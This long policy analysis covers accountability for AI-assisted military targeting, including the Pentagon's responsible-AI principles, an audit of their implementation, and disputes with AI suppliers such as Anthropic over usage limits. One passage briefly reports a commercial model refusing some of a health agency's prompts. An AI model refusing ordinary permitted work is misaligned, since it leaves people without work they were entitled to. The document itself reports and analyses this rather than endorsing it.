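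Heller is right that a ban could lead to more deaths if the alternative is a tired soldier with worse judgement. His point about automation bias is less useful to the analyst, who has to decide before anyone knows whether the software is right. Heller's burden of proof would be hard to meet for a system like Lavender, since no error rate for Israel's older, human methods is public. Bo's approach explains the plumber's death better, but courts or governments would have to change the law to convict people for risks they should have understood. She also offers no rule for how much risk is too much.

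### Institutional choices

Filler (2026), writing for a Pentagon institute that teaches security officials, denies in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that technology creates an accountability gap. He attributes any gap to a "deliberate or negligent institutional choice". He draws a comparison with a ship's captain who is asleep when her crew causes a collision. The US Navy still relieves her of command, because she was responsible for building a crew that could act properly without her.

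On this view, everyone in the plumber's case shares responsibility. The developer answers for foreseeable flaws in the design, the analyst for using judgement, the commander for authorising the strike, and the state for its laws and institutions. A commander who cannot explain when the software is reliable is not entitled to delegate to it. Filler also argues that avoiding AI does not free a commander from blame. Suppose a commander can choose between a tightly constrained AI system that is more precise but less proven, and a human process that is more predictable but worse at telling civilians from fighters. If he knowingly chooses the human process, Filler argues, he accepts harm he could have foreseen and avoided.

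Filler is persuasive about where the gap comes from. In the example, people decided to buy the software, to strike the men it flagged and to allow 15 seconds for each. But a war crimes court cannot convict a commander without proof of intent or knowledge, which the navy does not need to remove a captain. Filler's solution also depends on institutions disciplining people for following the institutions' own procedures. The Pentagon has not publicly disciplined anyone over Minab.

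### Using software with a known error rate

The plumber's commander had read in the manual that one flagged man in ten was not a fighter, about the rate officers reported for Lavender. His use of the software does not necessarily mean that he accepted the deaths of civilians. The table shows what he could have expected if he struck every flagged man, the errors were independent, and the analysts' checks caught none of them.

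| Strikes on flagged men | Expected number of men wrongly killed | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 7 | 0.7 | 52% |
| 22 | 2.2 | 90% |
| 44 | 4.4 | 99% |

If a commander knows before a strike that there is a 10% chance the target is not a fighter, he is far from aware that a civilian death "will occur in the ordinary course of events". After 44 such strikes, he can be almost certain that he has killed at least one man who was not a fighter, though he doesn't know which. His guilt may therefore depend on whether a court considers each attack separately or the campaign as a whole.

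The ICC would probably consider each attack separately, because the crime is intentionally directing an attack against civilians. The commander directed each attack at a man who, as far as he knew, was 90% likely to be a fighter. Bo notes that the court's 2008 decision in the case of Germain Katanga and Mathieu Ngudjolo Chui, two Congolese militia leaders, required direct intent for this kind of crime. A prosecution based only on the error rate would probably fail.

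A court that accepted recklessness would be more open to the argument, but it could not treat every known risk as criminal, since human informants and aerial photographs can also be misleading. The prosecutor would have to prove that the plumber was a civilian, that the commander knew the error rate applied to men like the plumber, and that the commander knew the 15-second check would not catch the mistake. Proof that the commander refused a better check to save time would help greatly. If he used the software after learning that strikes based on it had already killed several tradesmen, he could hardly plead ignorance, as Heller says of operators who keep using a weapon they know to be unpredictable. The prosecutor would lack such evidence if the force never investigated whom it had killed.

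Sparrow considers a comparison with artillery, where the officer who orders fire accepts the risk that some shells will land off target. But planners can include a known miss rate in their estimate of civilian deaths, and the commander must then justify those deaths. They usually leave out the 10% chance that the target himself is a civilian, because the file lists him as a fighter. A force could add 0.1 expected civilian deaths to the estimate for every such strike before counting anyone nearby. That would make the risk visible, but the commander would still have to decide whether a 10% doubt was enough to presume that the man was a civilian.

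### Cases before the courts

Bo reported in 2025 that nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system. The ICC issued arrest warrants in November 2024 for Benjamin Netanyahu and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. In its announcement, the court cited starvation and attacks on civilians but did not mention targeting software.

The most recent proceedings concern Minab. On 22 November 2026, the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV reported in *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack* (2026) that the Iranian government had submitted evidence to courts in those five countries. Eight days later, Press TV's *‘They never came home’* (2026) covered the first hearing of a civil case in Tehran, at which survivors and bereaved families described the attack. AI may have played a part in the strike, but Press TV's announcements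 of the cases do not mention it, and at the start of December it was not clear that any court would examine the software.

The foreign claims face serious obstacles. Countries generally give one another immunity from civil suits over what their armed forces do in war. American courts are reluctant to review the choice of military targets. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan, and the owners sued. A federal appeals court dismissed their claim in 2010 because it considered the decision to attack a political question. A court in Tehran can hear the families' claims and award damages, but the United States is very unlikely to pay.

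Bringing a case in an international court is no easier. Neither Iran nor the United States belongs to the International Criminal Court (ICC), so it could take up the Minab strike only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred the case, and the United States could veto a referral. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, needs the consent of both sides. Palestine joined the ICC in 2015, so the ICC can try crimes committed in Gaza even though Israel is not a member. It could therefore hear a case about the use of Lavender more easily than one about the Minab strike, but a prosecutor would have to obtain the records and prove what the officers knew.

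## The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI and what auditors found

Courts seldom examine mistaken strikes, so civilians near a target depend mainly on the rules that armed forces set for themselves. The Pentagon has published more of these rules for AI than any other military. But its rules omit some dangers, too few people work on applying them, and later orders override some of them. Each problem needs a different remedy.

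### The five principles

Defence Secretary Mark Esper adopted five ethical principles for military AI in February 2020. The table summarises them as stated in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The last column applies them to the earlier hypothetical tool that labels vehicles in drone video and keeps marking water tankers as rocket launchers.

| Principle | What it requires | What it would mean for the tanker |
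|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Staff exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI | An analyst looks at the vehicle before accepting the label, and the commander answers for the strike |
| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | Testers check whether the model makes more mistakes in some regions than in others |
| Traceable | Relevant staff understand the technology, and can audit its methods and data sources | The unit can find out which version produced the label and what images it learned from |
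| Reliable | Each system has well-defined uses, with testing throughout its life | Testers try the model on tankers in this terrain, and again after every update |
| Governable | The department can detect unintended consequences and switch a system off | Somebody notices the repeated mistake and withdraws the model |

A force that followed all five principles would probably discover the problem with tankers. But the principles set no numerical limits, such as a maximum error rate or a minimum review time. An analyst who spends 15 seconds on a vehicle can call that appropriate care, and nobody could use the principles to prove otherwise.

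The principles also cover only AI, and the record that placed the Minab school inside a naval base was an ordinary database entry. A language model that reproduced it accurately would have been reliable in the usual sense. Only a reading of "traceable" broad enough to cover data sources would have led anyone to ask how old the entry was.

*Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, describes how the Pentagon tried to put the principles into practice. In May 2021 the deputy defence secretary set six priorities, including governance, "warfighter trust" and checking requirements. The 2022 Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway turned these priorities into 64 lines of effort and assigned each to an office. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) provides guidance and tools, while the armed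 services and defence agencies do most of the work on their own systems.

For a decision-support system, this means that its buyers should write the principles into its specifications, and that others should test it against the principles, train its users and monitor it once it is in service. CDAO promises on its *Responsible AI* web page that "We do not develop or deploy AI capabilities unless they are aligned" with the principles.

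### Who the principles protect

None of the five principles mentions civilians in the target area. The people who must understand the system are "relevant personnel", meaning the Pentagon's own. The Department of Defense opens the pathway by saying that the document is meant to ensure that "our citizens, warfighters, and leaders" can trust what the department's AI produces. A family living beside a suspected launcher in Iraq does not belong to any of these groups. The department also says that the pathway removes hesitancy and helps it move faster.

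The principles therefore primarily protect users from bad tools, and protect other people indirectly. The two groups' interests often coincide. A commander who fires at a water tanker mislabeled as a missile launcher wastes a missile and leaves the real launcher in place, so he and the tanker's driver both want accurate labels.

The interests of the force and of tanker drivers diverge when a mistake does little harm to the force. Suppose engineers can adjust the model to miss fewer launchers but raise more false alarms. American soldiers within range of the launchers would be safer, and tanker drivers would be in more danger. If the tool's defined use is finding launchers, a tester could report the adjusted model as more reliable, and the five principles don't require the tester to consider the danger to the drivers.

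The Pentagon can reply that the laws of war already protect civilians and that the principles were meant to add to those laws rather than repeat them. That answer is fair for commanders, who have lawyers and legal training, but weaker for engineers and buyers, because the duty of distinction does not specify what a test should measure. Leaving civilians out of the design principles is poor evidence that anyone considered them expendable. At most, it resembles the technical orientation that Opotow described.

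### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon has firmer rules for weapons in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Designers must build weapons so that the people in charge of them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever force is used. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development can begin, and three senior officials must approve it again before troops can use it. Some autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, but only for uses against equipment, such as incoming missiles. A weapon intended to select people as targets needs the review unless the deputy defence secretary waives it because of an urgent military need. A War on the Rocks article defending the directive points out that it does not ban any type of autonomous weapon.

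The directive's requirements probably don't apply to a tool like Maven, because the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems and Maven's display doesn't fire weapons. If engineers built the same detection software into an armed drone that suggested targets to its operator, the drone would probably count as a semi-autonomous weapon. It would then need rigorous testing but not senior approval, although the tanker driver would be in much the same danger as with Maven.

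Some of the requirements that do not apply to Maven would suit it well. A weapon's display must be easy for operators to understand and give them clear feedback on the system's status. The weapon's data sources must be open to audit. A targeting display built to that standard might show the age of every database entry beside its coordinates.

The directive is also poorly suited to preventing mistakes about what a target is. It is meant to prevent "unintended engagements", which its glossary defines mainly as the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target. If the accounts of the Minab strike are right, the planners meant to hit the building but were wrong about what it was used for.

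Even where the directive applies, the meaning of "appropriate" is open to argument. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 government paper that calls it "a flexible term" because no fixed level of judgment suits every situation. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for keeping the phrase without clarifying it. War on the Rocks defends the emphasis on judgment, arguing that people exercise it when they authorise force before deploying a weapon, and that ordinary missiles also fly without constant supervision.

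Flexibility makes sense when a ship's crew has seconds to stop a missile. It is harder to justify when an analyst could spend an hour studying a list of people or buildings, because it lets a commander choose a very short check and call it appropriate.

The 2023 text still appears to be in force, with no public sign of a revision in 2025 or 2026. In June 2026 a Senate committee endorsed a draft that would write the directive's standard of human judgment into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A July article in Just Security was still discussing how the Pentagon should update the directive's definitions.

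### The October 2026 audit

Between June and August 2025, GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. The ten included the Army, the Navy and Special Operations Command. They also included the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose database contained the false entry for the Minab school, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over much of Maven. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

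EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* reports that in four of the ten projects, respondents said no requirements matched the department's six priorities for responsible AI. In three, they did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment. Four said their offices had not identified the operational risks.

In military procurement, a requirement is a written statement of what a system must do. If no requirement covers bias or traceability, the supplier has no duty to address them and the testers have nothing to test. A respondent who doesn't know whether anyone will monitor a system also can't say how the department would notice it mislabelling tankers. These answers are hard to reconcile with the CDAO's promise, though a project could meet the principles without writing them into its requirements.

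The audit also found some progress. All ten components had taken at least one step on governance, nine had set up or begun to set up oversight bodies, and seven had started to establish oversight activities such as reviews. GAO warned that its sample could not represent the department, which had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026 and probably had more. The components also reported on their own work, so actual practice may be worse than the survey suggests.

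Two of the problems components described are especially relevant to targeting. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a Marine Corps respondent said the responsible-AI tools were not available in the classified environment, where most targeting takes place. An Air Force respondent said suppliers of proprietary models were not transparent about the models' data, algorithms or characteristics. Staff can hardly audit a model's data sources, as the principle of traceability requires, if the supplier keeps them secret.

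The central office was short of staff. A 2023 memo had authorised ten posts for responsible AI, including one for an AI ethicist. In *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, Oliverio (2026) reported that the office had filled three of them by February 2026. CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring. In April 2026, four years after the Pentagon published the pathway, 29 of its 64 lines of effort were still unfinished.

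Three people could not review 378 projects, but the pathway did not require them to, because each service was supposed to check its own systems. This arrangement depends on the services learning from one another, but the council that existed for this purpose held no meetings from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials attributed this to other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. During the gap, four components had problems that they said collaboration would have helped to solve. The Air Force, for instance, struggled to get examples of good practice from other components while building its own oversight system.

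If one service found that a model confused tankers with launchers, it would have had no regular forum for warning the others. The gap began before the current administration took office, so a new AI policy did not cause it. The cause seems to be neglect of a rule that everyone still claimed to support.

GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter that sets its responsibilities and meeting schedule, and that it address the staff shortage. The department agreed to both by email, but GAO still lists them as open, with no completion date. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out older recommendations on AI. One of these was to set a timetable for defining the AI workforce, and GAO reported no further response to it by September 2025. The Pentagon's agreement is therefore weak evidence that it will fill the posts.

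In August 2025 the department also moved the CDAO down a level, from reporting to the deputy secretary to reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering. Andrew Mapes, the office's second-ranking official at the time, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change was letting the office move much more quickly. He may be right about delivering software, but the office is responsible both for making AI trustworthy and for getting it to troops sooner, and its superiors now press it much harder to deliver AI sooner.

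### The civilian-harm plan and its cuts

The Pentagon's AI principles did not mention civilians, but it had a separate policy that did. In 2018 Congress required it to develop a policy on civilian harm. In 2022, after press investigations of mistaken strikes in Afghanistan and Syria, the department published the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which contained more than 100 actions, according to Just Security. These included setting up teams to study where civilians live and move, and "red teams" to challenge the identification of targets. A red team might have prevented a mistake like the 2021 Kabul strike, in which operators followed the wrong car.

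The plan created a steering committee and, in 2023, a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The Intercept (2026) reported that the centre had 40 civilian staff and had trained 212 people from the military commands, the intelligence agencies and the State Department. A defence official said that the centre was just "hitting its stride" in late 2024.

In May 2026, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, examined what had happened since. According to Stars and Stripes' (2026) summary of the findings, the department made progress until 2025, but after February 2025 the acting policy chief and the secretary of the Army proposed major changes. Hegseth never announced a decision on them, but funding stopped. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* reports that officials had proposed eliminating or greatly reducing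 the centre and other parts of the plan. A senior Democratic congressman told the Army's leaders that they were breaking the law by defunding it.

Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that Hegseth polled the top commanders about cutting the programme, and that senior officers advised keeping it. Hegseth has argued publicly that overbearing rules of engagement hold soldiers back. Someone who shares that view could also say that commanders and their lawyers already have a legal duty to protect civilians and don't need a separate centre to remind them. However, if the programme had been getting in the way of operations, the senior officers would have had the most to gain from its removal. The article also reports that the backlash may bring a partial restoration.

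The cuts also weakened the AI rules. The principle of governability requires the department to be able to detect the unintended consequences of an AI system. A civilian death is the gravest consequence of a bad target recommendation, and The Intercept (2026) reported that the military had stopped funding a database that tracked such deaths. On the day the inspector general's findings came out, the commander of the war in Iran said that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. A former chief of harm assessments at the centre called the inspector general's report a "whitewash" that played down the damage.

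Without such records, a team responsible for Maven could measure how fast analysts processed targets but not how often the wrong people died. The Intercept has also reported that the department introduced AI assessments while cutting civilian-protection staff. Software could help search reports of civilian deaths, as long as some people remain to investigate what it finds.

### The "AI-first" strategy

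On 9 January 2026, seven weeks before the war with Iran, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025, to become an "AI-first" force. His strategy memo (Department of War, 2026) describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". Hegseth argues that commercial models are improving so quickly that troops should not have to use versions that are months old. He wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. One of the first projects is to develop AI agents for planning and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

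The memo mentions "adversaries" but never names China, though China is the rival American officials usually have in mind and has the only other AI industry of comparable strength. War on the Rocks gives a more specific military reason for urgency: in a war in the Indo-Pacific, American forces might lose reliable communications and need weapons that can work without them. That supports faster work on autonomous weapons more than on a targeting display that depends on constant streams of data.

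Hegseth's most important judgment is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI system does what people intend. He gives no estimate of either risk. Moving slowly could cost lives. An older model might miss a launcher that then kills American troops, or misidentify a tanker that a newer model would recognise. But the memo does not distinguish between a flawed model that drafts emails and one that proposes targets. The people most at risk from a flawed targeting model are outside the department, and the memo uses the word "civilian" only once, to refer to the Pentagon's own employees.

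The department could move quickly without testing less. If it kept 4,000 labelled images of vehicles ready, it could run each new model on them in an afternoon. A model with a 2% error rate would make about 80 mistakes and one with a 3% error rate about 120, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Finding out whether analysts catch those mistakes would take longer, because they would first have to work with the new version. A 30-day deadline could leave enough time to test the model on images but not to test how well analysts catch its mistakes.

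Hegseth treats testing partly as an obstacle. The memo lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate, and creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech published by Air University, he said, "we are blowing up these barriers." Some sources of delay should be removed, such as requiring two offices to certify the same software separately. But the principle of reliability consists largely of testing, so a waiver could remove most of its content even if the principle formally remained.

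The memo also redefines "Responsible AI". Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism", Hegseth says that the department must not use models with ideological "tuning" and must use models whose suppliers do not restrict lawful military uses. He told the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line. He did not repeal the five principles, and in October GAO still described them as the basis of Responsible AI. But the new priorities concern what a model will say and do, and do not address whether anyone can trace its sources or notice its mistakes.

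The five principles, the pathway and Directive 3000.09 are all department policy, so on the memo's wording the board could waive parts of any of them, though it could not waive the laws of war. More money could provide staff to carry out a testing requirement, but it would not protect the requirement from a waiver. A statute would, which is one reason the Senate draft on human judgment matters. Neither money nor a statute would help a tanker driver whom the requirement never covered. To help him, somebody would have to rewrite the requirement so that testers count the people a model wrongly marks.

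Legal requirements can still go unmet for lack of staff. Congress had required a policy on civilian harm by law, but the department ended the funding. The Intercept (2026) reported that ten Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth in July 2026 that the cuts had left the Pentagon unable to meet its legal duties.

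## Limits that AI suppliers set on military use

Hegseth's January 2026 memo also required every Pentagon contract for AI services to allow "any lawful use". Until then, a supplier's contract had been one of the few restraints on military AI that the department could not waive on its own. Since 2018, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have each tried to restrain an armed force by withholding a product or attaching conditions to it. Each time, the force continued with other suppliers or said it could.

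### Google's withdrawal from Maven

In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the company's work on Project Maven. Google replied that its software only flagged images for people to review. In June it told staff that it would not renew the contract. That month Pichai also published AI principles that ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to cause or "directly facilitate injury to people". He added that Google would still help armed forces with work such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

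A tool that recommends people to strike arguably directly facilitates injury, even if an officer approves each strike. But Google could have argued that its main purpose was intelligence. The company alone decided what its principles meant, and it was free to change them.

Google removed the list of banned uses from its AI principles in February 2025. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, cited global competition over AI and wrote that democracies should lead its development. The new principles promise human oversight and respect for international law, commitments that armed forces already say they meet. Five months later the Pentagon awarded AI contracts to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI, as Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*.

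### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft (2025) said in May that its reviews had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers. On 6 August The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the military's Unit 8200 was storing a huge collection of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Nine days later Microsoft, whose standard terms prohibit storing data from mass surveillance of civilians, hired a law firm to investigate.

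On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for an Israeli military unit. The review examined Microsoft's own business records and not the customer's files, because the company had promised its customers privacy. The records supported parts of The Guardian's reporting. Smith credited the newspaper with having sources whose information Microsoft could not obtain.

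Microsoft's decision concerned surveillance, but it was also relevant to targeting. According to Daily Sabah's *Microsoft curbs some services to Israel over mass Gaza surveillance*, journalists had found that the Israeli military transcribed and translated intercepted messages on Azure, then checked them against its own AI targeting systems. Software like Lavender depends on such data. Microsoft still did not forbid the military to choose targets, and it continued to supply cybersecurity services.

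Microsoft's cut-off probably came too late to deprive Unit 8200 of much. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes The Guardian's finding that the unit appeared to have moved the data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the August report. Intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud. According to Lawfare, Israeli officials told local media that they had backed up the data and that the decision had done no damage. The officials had an obvious reason to play down the loss, but seven weeks did pass between the first report and Microsoft's decision. A review careful enough to be fair to a customer also gives the customer time to move its data elsewhere.

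### Anthropic's two restrictions

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The company's usage policy for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

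Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), explained the company's limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" when selecting and engaging targets. He thought such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to run them. He also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

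The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It objected to a supplier having any say. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had told officials in December that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Still, if Michael's account is accurate, a commander who wanted an exception in an emergency would have needed the company's permission.

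On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep hostile suppliers out of sensitive systems, or might invoke a law that could compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defence.

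The war with Iran began the following morning, while Claude was still running inside Maven. The negotiations had not fully ended either. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about draft contract language, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

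| | Defence procurement law (section 3252) | Supply chain security law of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Set aside the designation on 27 August 2026 | Upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September 2026 |

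In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model. Officials had also continued to discuss working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, which made little sense if they feared sabotage. But she said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

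Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the Washington court's majority considered Anthropic's good intentions irrelevant. The judges wrote that the 2018 law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." They also disagreed with Lin about the Pentagon's motive, finding that it had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at subversion and deceit, and that Anthropic had enforced its restrictions openly. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

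On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as open in November. At the start of December 2026, no decision on the petition had been made public, so the designation under the 2018 law remained in force.

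The rulings matter to other suppliers because they affect how much a company could lose by refusing the government. Losing a contract means losing one customer, but Anthropic estimated that the government's full set of measures, including the ban on dealing with military contractors, could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

### What a supplier can see and enforce

Microsoft could switch off its services because they ran on its own computers, but Anthropic had no such control. The district court found it undisputed that Anthropic's role in deployment ended when it handed the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. Anthropic could not read the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool gave each prompt a risk score, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The court described the usage policy as "a purely contractual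 limit".

A supplier has to rely on its customer, a journalist or a whistleblower to tell it about a breach. Nobody has established that Claude repeated the false database entry for the Minab school, but if it did, Anthropic could not have learned this from its own systems.

It is even harder for a supplier to tell what its model is doing inside another company's product. For example, an analyst might use Maven to send the model 40 intelligence reports and ask which buildings in a town an enemy unit is using. A separate program might then match the answers to coordinates and rank the buildings for attack. Even if the supplier could read the prompt, it could not tell whether the analyst wanted a briefing or a list of targets, and only Palantir and the military would know what happened to the answer.

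A supplier can also lose the military's trust by asking a contractor how its technology was used. According to media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, the company raised concerns with Palantir about the use of its technology in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. Michael still cited Anthropic's question to Palantir as a reason to doubt that the company would keep its software working.

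A supplier has more power through training than through a contract, because it can train a model to refuse certain requests. This happened by accident in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. The Pentagon tests each new model before approving it, so it would probably notice an outright refusal, but it might not notice a subtle change in the quality of answers.

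The Washington judges relied on this power to shape a model. Anthropic had told them that it had no remote "kill switch", and they answered that it influences Claude's behaviour by training every new version. On their reading of the law, a supplier that builds a restriction into its model gives the Pentagon grounds to exclude that supplier. If the restriction is only in the contract, the supplier has to rely on the Pentagon to report its own breaches.

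### Proposing targets for human approval

Even if both restrictions had been perfectly enforced, they would not have affected Maven's ordinary work. Amodei's definition of fully autonomous weapons covers only those that remove people from the decision entirely. He described partially autonomous weapons as vital to the defence of democracy and listed operational planning among the military's existing uses of Claude. A system in which a model proposes a thousand targets and an officer approves each one is not a fully autonomous weapon, even if each approval takes only 20 seconds, the time one officer reported for Lavender.

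Amodei's worry about reliability also applies when a model proposes targets for human review. A model that makes too many mistakes to choose targets alone will make the same mistakes when it proposes them. Whether those mistakes kill anyone depends largely on whether the reviewer has the time and means to check each proposal. Anthropic could have asked for a minimum standard of review, but no such condition was among the terms in dispute. Google's 2018 principles were vague, but they came closer to covering target proposals than Anthropic's restrictions did eight years later.

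Anthropic's other restriction protects only Americans, whereas the people whose phone data fed Israel's targeting systems were Palestinians. Amodei supports lawful foreign intelligence work, and American law also gives foreigners abroad much weaker privacy protection, so the distinction is conventional. Microsoft's rule, by contrast, protects civilians in any country. Under a policy like Anthropic's, an American agency could collect the calls of an entire foreign city and use Claude to search them for suspects.

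### Whether companies should have a say

Anthropic bases its case for setting limits mainly on its knowledge of its own models. In a January 2026 email to the Pentagon, Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from understanding the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that Anthropic was not second-guessing the department's operational expertise. A supplier that sells a model for a task it knows the model does badly also shares moral responsibility for the results, whether or not it is legally liable.

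But knowing how a model fails gives its supplier a better reason to warn the customer than to overrule the customer. An engineer can warn that a model confuses schools with barracks and leave the decision to the commander. AI companies have not always given such warnings, judging by the Air Force respondent's complaint in the October 2026 audit.

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Thayer (2026) makes a more measured version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but says that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Another argument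 is that voters can remove a government but have no say over Anthropic's board. Google's reversal in 2025 also shows how easily a company can abandon a limit. A future supplier might also forbid something that would have saved lives.

In announcing Microsoft's decision, Smith replied that the company "is not a government or a country" and, like any company, decides what to sell. Anthropic likewise accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and offered to help with the change. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that no private company should take part in operational decisions. The two sides therefore agreed on more than their rhetoric suggested. The government is free to go elsewhere when a supplier sets its terms before the sale, but a supplier has much more leverage once its model runs in a dozen systems, and the Pentagon had let itself become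 dependent.

Neither side's argument offers much to people in the target area. The families in Minab cannot vote in American elections and were not Anthropic's customers. An elected government's authority comes from its own citizens, and the people it bombs have to rely on the laws of war. "Any lawful use" would protect them well if the courts or the Pentagon reliably checked whether each use was lawful, but neither does.

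### Grok and other replacements in Maven

In June 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, stated under oath that Maven was using another company's model, xAI's Grok, according to an AFP report in Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*. Stanley said that Maven had enabled American forces to hit 2,000 targets within 96 hours, and praised the efficiency that Grok made possible. *Musk’s Grok chatbot used to launch thousands of missiles at Iran* (Fields, 2026) quotes the same passage as crediting Grok, rather than Maven, with the strikes.

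AFP's reading is more plausible. If the 96 hours were the first four days of the war, Claude was in Maven at the time, but it is unclear whether Grok was. Stanley also had a reason to emphasise Grok. The government submitted the statement in a lawsuit over gas turbines at an xAI data centre, to show that the military needed the company's computers. The statement is good evidence that Grok was in Maven by June, but weak evidence of what Grok contributed to any strike.

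In September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said Maven's users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either. In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the military had already replaced Claude with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Both men had an interest in making the change sound easy. The Pentagon missed the 180-day deadline it had set in early March, which suggests that the work was harder than they implied.

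### Whether one refusal changes anything

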